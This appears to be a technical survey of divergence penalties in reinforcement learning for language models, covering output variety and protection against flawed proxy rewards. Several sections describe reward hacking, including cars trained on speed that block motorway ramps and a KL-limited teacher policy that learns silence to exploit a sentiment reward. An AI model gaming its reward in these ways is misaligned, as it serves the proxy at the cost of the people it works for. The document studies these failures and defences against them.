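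*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that policy-gradient training without an entropy bonus is the limiting case of matching a target with reverse KL, and that the target in this limit is a single best response. The claim about the target is wrong when several responses tie for the highest reward, because the limit is then an even split among them. Within each group of samples, the paper's method sets a target share for each response according to its reward. It then penalises the squared difference between that target and the policy's own length-adjusted share, rather than using forward KL.

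### Comparisons on language models

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of divergences on pass@k. Before training, the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt from the original model. They put the prompts it nearly always solved into a retention set, where training minimised a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence using stored correct responses. On the remaining prompts, they trained the model on reward alone.

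The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to write database queries. Bird is the test set from the training domain, Spider is a different set of database problems, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. "Greedy" means the model makes one attempt, always choosing the most likely next token.

| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
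|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL perform almost equally on Bird. Forward KL does better on problems unlike those in training, which suggests that it mainly helps by preventing forgetting. Training on stored correct answers rehearses them, which would probably help even a model that was already varied. The two versions also differ in more than the direction of the KL, because the forward version learns from the original model's correct responses, while the reverse version averages over the trained policy's own responses.

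Too much rehearsal can lower greedy accuracy. When the researchers applied the Jensen–Shannon loss to all the prompts as well as training on reward, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, and average pass@k rose from 65.4% before training to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon. Reward training therefore doesn't always reduce pass@k, even without a remedy.

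Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems with no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The table shows averages across five benchmarks. The last column shows the best result from five other methods for preserving variety, including entropy bonuses and training directly on pass@k.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | Uniform-correct, pass@1 | Uniform-correct, pass@64 | Best other method, pass@64 |
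|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 74.8% | 39.7% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 79.7% | 47.6% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 68.4% | 33.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% |

The gains over GRPO are consistent, though pass@1 falls by two points for the smallest model and very slightly for the others. The method beats the best alternative by less than one point each time. Its largest gain on a single benchmark, 13 points on the 2024 AIME with Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems out of 30. The method also scores higher on a more direct measure of variety. Lochab and colleagues counted the share of equations in each correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. This share averaged 0.215 for the method, 0.182 for GRPO and 0.154 for GRPO with an entropy bonus. The low figure for the entropy bonus fits the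 distinction between random wording and different solutions, since a bonus on all text can raise entropy without adding new ways to solve a problem.

GX-Chen and colleagues report no pass@k results for MARA, and its effects on realistic tasks were smaller than in the task with two numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations and tested it on creative questions. The model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training and 3.96 after GRPO. MARA raised the average to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, but the standard errors were about 0.25. A measure based on the meaning of the answers showed no improvement over GRPO. MARA had a clearer advantage on a reward model not used in training, scoring 1.45 and 1.60 against 1.32 for GRPO.

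The squared-difference method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* improved solutions to hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes through many cities. On text problems, its solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a reference solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, counting failed attempts as zero. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. These results don't measure variety directly, because a method could find better solutions by exploring more during training and still end with a narrow policy. The paper also compares squared error with Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the squared-error scores in that comparison differ from those in the main results on what the paper labels as the same benchmark, so the comparison doesn't reliably show which divergence works better.

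Some of these remedies may stop working when training runs longer. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two GRPO variants, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. With all five methods, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. The researchers attribute the drop to the models losing whole problem-solving strategies.

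A strategy here means a group of responses that training tends to reinforce together. On a set of mathematics problems, responses that used the same method usually reinforced each other, while those that used different methods had little effect on each other or made each other less likely. This interaction could make collapse faster and harder to reverse in a real network, but the model with one logit per answer leaves it out.

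Huang and colleagues also prove that a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot prevent collapse when one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by a large enough margin relative to β. This is the same narrow optimum at the level of strategies. The proof doesn't apply to strategies with equal rewards or cover every divergence. Their remedy uses another language model to suggest several methods for each training problem, and adds a term that balances the trained model's progress across those methods. It beat the alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points with Qwen and 11.5 with Phi. Some of that gain may come from the suggested methods, which the trained model might not have found by sampling its own responses.

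## Divergence penalties when the reward is a flawed proxy

A divergence penalty that does little for variety may still protect against errors in the reward. Companies that train language models on human preferences usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses. Most of those responses come from the reference policy or a similar one, so the proxy reward is fairly accurate for responses like these and may be badly wrong for others. A policy that stays close to the reference should therefore mostly give responses that the proxy scores correctly.

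In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised policies against a simple proxy and measured the results with a separate reward that stood in for the real one. As the policies moved away from the reference, the real reward rose at first and then fell. Staying close to the reference need not be valuable in itself here, but it must limit how misleading the proxy can be. Divergences differ greatly in how well they do that.

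### One response in a billion

Suppose the reference gives a certain garbled response once in a billion times. The response is worthless, but the proxy wrongly scores it 1,000, while every other response scores between 0 and 1. A policy that gives the garbled response 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, raises the expected proxy reward by about 10. Its reverse KL from the reference is

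0.01 log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 log 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151

while its chi-squared divergence is about 10⁻⁹ × (10⁷)², or 100,000. At β = 0.5, a KL penalty subtracts 0.08 from the gain of 10, and a chi-squared penalty subtracts 50,000.

The optimal policies differ just as much. Under the KL penalty at β = 0.5, a reward of 1,000 multiplies the garbled response's weight by exp(2,000), so the optimal policy gives that response almost every time. Keeping its probability below 1% would take a β of about 62, at which a reward difference of 1 between two ordinary responses changes their relative odds by less than 2%. Under the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.5, the optimal policy makes the garbled response about 1,000 times as likely as before, which raises its probability to only one in a million.

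The table compares four measures of distance for the 1% policy. The last column gives the condition that the proxy's errors on the reference's responses must meet for a limit on that measure to also limit the average error under the new policy.

| Measure | Value for the 1% policy | Condition on the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.010 | Bounded |
| Reverse KL | 0.151 | Tail no heavier than exponential |
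| Chi-squared | 100,000 | Finite variance |
| Largest ratio p/ref | 10,000,000 | Finite average size |

The guarantee for chi-squared follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If X is the error (proxy minus true reward) and w is the ratio p/ref, the average error rises by E_ref[(w − 1)(X − E_ref[X])]. This is at most the standard deviation of X under the reference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the example, these two factors are 0.0316 and 316, and their product is the full gain of 10.

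For reverse KL, the formula for the best penalised score gives, for any β,

E_p[X] ≤ β log E_ref[exp(X/β)] + β KL(p||ref).

This bound is useful only if the average of exp(X/β) is finite for some β. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best choice of β limits the rise to σ√(2 KL), which is 0.55σ when the KL divergence is 0.151.

Forward KL did well at preserving variety, but it is the weakest safeguard of the four because its penalty hardly depends on how rare the new response is. Code that puts the K3 estimator in the loss applies something closer to forward KL, so it may protect less against overrated rare responses than intended.

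### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the example. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target expected proxy reward and any positive KL bound, however small, some policy reaches the target while its KL divergence from the reference stays within the bound.

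Suppose the proxy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. The expected proxy reward then rises by at least about 10, whatever t is. At t = 1,000, this is the one-in-a-billion example, and the KL divergence is 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003, because the policy produces such responses once in 100,000 attempts. If the reference probability of exceeding t were exp(−t) instead, the divergence would stay near 10, because the log of the ratio between the two probabilities would grow roughly in proportion to t, offsetting the drop in how often the policy produces these responses.

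As the divergence goes to zero, the true reward returns to the reference's level, provided the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, because in this limit the policy does as well as the reference. They also point out that these low-divergence policies are only one family of policies with high proxy reward. With a fixed penalty strength, they think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence without limit, and the true reward might then rise too. With a cap on the divergence, they expect little or no improvement in the true reward.

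Their result for light tails is more hopeful. Suppose the proxy is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is an independent error. The penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so it favours high V as strongly as it would without the error. If V and X are normally distributed with standard deviations 1 and 2, then at β = 0.5 the proxy rises by 10, of which 2 is true improvement and 8 is error. As β falls, the true reward grows without limit. This requires tails thinner than exponential, since otherwise no optimum exists at small β.

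Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that it is not enough to assume instead that the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose V again follows a bell curve, and the proxy has errors of this kind only for mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1. Responses with very high proxy scores can then be nearly all mediocre ones with large errors, because excellent responses are rarer. As the threshold for keeping a response rises, the average true reward of those kept falls back to zero.

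To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail, though scores for random text were more ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, overrated. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and its average reward by only about 0.026. The sequence was far rarer than one in a billion, and the reward model did not overrate it by much.

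Heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality depend on each other, for instance because text that exploits a reward model also tends to be bad text. Their search for heavy tails covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and future rewards may be heavy-tailed. Profits from share trading are, and clipping them would teach a trading agent to ignore huge losses.

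### A correlation that breaks

The errors that matter are often ordinary consequences of a reasonable proxy rather than anomalous scores. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers self-driving cars that share a motorway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards high average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. Cars trained on speed alone block the entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while drivers stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely.

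Under one definition, a proxy is a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes rewards unrelated to the goal. It also excludes a policy that games the proxy but still earns more true reward than a poor base policy, which some people would call hacking.

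Their theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)].

The proof uses the same inequality as before. The standardised proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so the rest of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward. With a correlation of r = 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375.

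In the one-in-a-billion example, if the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, its correlation with the proxy is 0.994. A designer who checked the proxy on responses from the reference policy would find it excellent. The policy that gives the garbled response 1% of the time has a proxy gain of 33 standard deviations, and the divergence term cancels all of it.

Both terms in the brackets are zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the bracketed expression can't earn less true reward than the base policy, though it may earn no more. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that guaranteeing an improvement is difficult in general.

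For tasks with many steps, the theorem uses the divergence between occupancy measures, because expected return is an average over the states and actions visited. Comparing the two policies' action probabilities in each state is not enough. Suppose a robot works for 10,000 steps in a building with a cellar whose door locks behind it. At each step outside the cellar, the reference policy enters with probability one in a million and the trained policy with probability 1%. Inside, both act identically. The trained policy spends about 99% of its time in the cellar, compared with 0.5% for the reference. Yet the KL penalty on its actions averages less than 0.001 per step, because the penalty is zero once the robot is inside. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' shares of time inside and outside the cellar is about 195.

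Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can support a bound like theirs. They also test action-probability and occupancy penalties in five settings, estimating the occupancy divergence with a classifier, as the imitation method GAIL does. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

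| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
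| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | | |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancies mattered most in insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses at each step add up to dangerous glucose levels. Replacing KL with chi-squared usually helped less. In the language model test, results under the two penalties differed by 0.13, less than the spread between the KL runs. A single response has no later states, so action and occupancy penalties are the same in that test.

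Occupancy penalties also didn't always do better than action penalties. A chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than either action penalty. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its best true reward, but a designer with only a proxy couldn't choose the strength this way. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths, which is an advantage when the best strength can't be identified.

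### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy without a separate reward model. At the KL-penalised optimum, the reward equals β log w plus a constant, where w = p/ref, so engineers can substitute that expression for the reward and fit the policy directly to people's choices between responses. The new method makes a one-line change, replacing log w with w + log w, which corresponds to adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty.

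Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1. The optimum under KL alone can make a response up to exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as under the reference. Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 11. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, their policy falls short of any chosen competitor by an amount that grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 plus the competitor's chi-squared divergence from the reference. Matching the filtered model of the five-answer example, where C = 2, takes few comparisons, but no realistic dataset is large enough to match a policy that always gives a response with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference.

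The guarantee for DPO depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if the competitor is close to the reference. But the new guarantee makes the demanding assumptions that the model can represent the optimum and that people's choices follow a standard formula. Its bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

### Sampling from the best fraction

The strictest limit in the first table is on the largest probability ratio. Jessica Taylor used this limit to design the quantilizer, which ranks the reference's possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a utility function.

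Its guarantee follows directly from the definition. Restricting the reference to a fraction q of its probability, and rescaling, multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If each action y does some harm c(y) ≥ 0 that the proxy omits, then

E_p[c] = Σ p(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ ref(y) c(y) = E_ref[c]/q.

Choosing from the best 1% therefore causes at most 100 times the reference's expected harm, however that harm is distributed. A policy can guarantee this for every possible harm only if it makes no action more than 100 times as likely as the reference does. Among such policies, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward.

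A 1% quantilizer has a KL divergence of about log 100, or 4.6 nats. It gives the garbled response from the earlier example at most once in ten million attempts. Another policy with the same KL divergence could give that response a quarter of the time.

Engineers can get the same protection by drawing 100 responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. A response must be drawn to be kept, and the chance of drawing it in 100 tries is at most 100 times its reference probability.

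The filtered model is a quantilizer too, with q equal to the share of the reference's responses that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker also accepts a wrong answer that the reference gives once in 10,000 times. If the reference is correct half the time, the filtered model gives that wrong answer about once in 5,000 times. If the reference is correct only once in 1,000 times, the filtered model gives it once in 11 times. With a verifiable reward, the KL-penalised optimum gives the wrong answer no more often than the filtered model does, whatever the value of β. Training that reached this optimum would therefore be reasonably safe on easy prompts and risky on hard ones. Actual training can produce the wrong answer more often, because its updates don't preserve the relative odds of accepted answers.

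Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers proxies that may omit benefits as well as harms. Suppose a person does two things equally often, and the proxy omits a benefit of 1,000 from one and a harm of 1,000 from the other. The omissions cancel out if an agent imitates the person, but a quantilizer with q = ½ may choose only the harmful action. Carey proves that if the omitted part has no upper limit, pure imitation or, in some cases, pure optimisation has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer between the two never does.

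The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. Picking from the best tenth at each of ten steps can make a whole sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to choosing one policy for a multi-step problem. It models the unknown harm as a penalty on the reward at each step and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simple games with flawed proxies. The quantilizers had higher true scores than agents trained to maximise the proxy in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one, with q = 0.01. That was not the game with a theoretical guarantee. Small samples may partly explain why they didn't clearly beat imitation more often, since the best tenth of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only 38 games.

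### When the reference is itself an approximation

All these limits compare the policy with the reference, so they protect the designer only if the reference is safe. For a language model, the reference is usually a model trained to imitate human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ask whether a policy close to the imitator is also close to the people it imitates.

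A policy that stays close to an imitator of people need not be close to the people themselves. Suppose the imitator matches people except that once in 1,000 times it takes an action they never take. KL(people||imitator), the divergence that imitation training minimises, is only 0.001. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy||people) is infinite.

An imitator with limited data has good reason to leave such possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave as usual until some new event happens, and then maximise the proxy. Both fit the data equally well, because the event hasn't happened yet. If each variant takes 20 more bits to describe than the original hypothesis,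 the imitator must give such variants about a millionth of its belief. A policy can then switch to maximising the proxy after the event while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

More data helps very little. It rules out variants triggered by events that have already happened, but there are always simple events that have not happened yet. The description length of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

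Real language models are not ideal Bayesians, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and a policy penalised for diverging from Mixtral's distribution played the teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which silence was the likely continuation.

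With 10 nats of divergence, the teacher was silent less often. But a policy that always does something people do with a probability below one in 22,000 diverges from them by more than 10 nats, and Cohen and colleagues think that repeatedly ignoring a student is rarer than that. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy. The experiment had only a few runs and the failure was mild, but it supports their advice to track the total KL of a conversation rather than the average per token, since longer conversations gave the policy more time to benefit from the same initial divergence.

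Limiting probability ratios would reduce this problem. If the imitator assigns a behaviour a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer could raise it to at most one in 10,000. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis in the set. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so a policy within a given KL of the imitator is at least as close to the people. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model.

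A reference policy can also be too narrow. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference was a neural network fitted to an expert's movements. The network gives a bell curve over actions for each state. This curve became extremely narrow far from the demonstrations, where it should be wide because the network has no evidence there. The KL penalty grows with the square of the gap between the two policies' average actions, measured in the reference's standard deviations. If the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the penalty for a gap of 1 rises from 0.5 to 5,000, and the gradient grows by the same factor.

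The penalty then makes training unstable and pulls the robot towards actions that are little more than guesses. Setting a minimum width for the reference would prevent the huge penalty values, but the robot would still be pulled towards those guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and the robots learned considerably better. A narrow reference would be an even bigger problem with a chi-squared penalty, because the chi-squared divergence between two bell curves is infinite once the policy's variance is at least twice the reference's.
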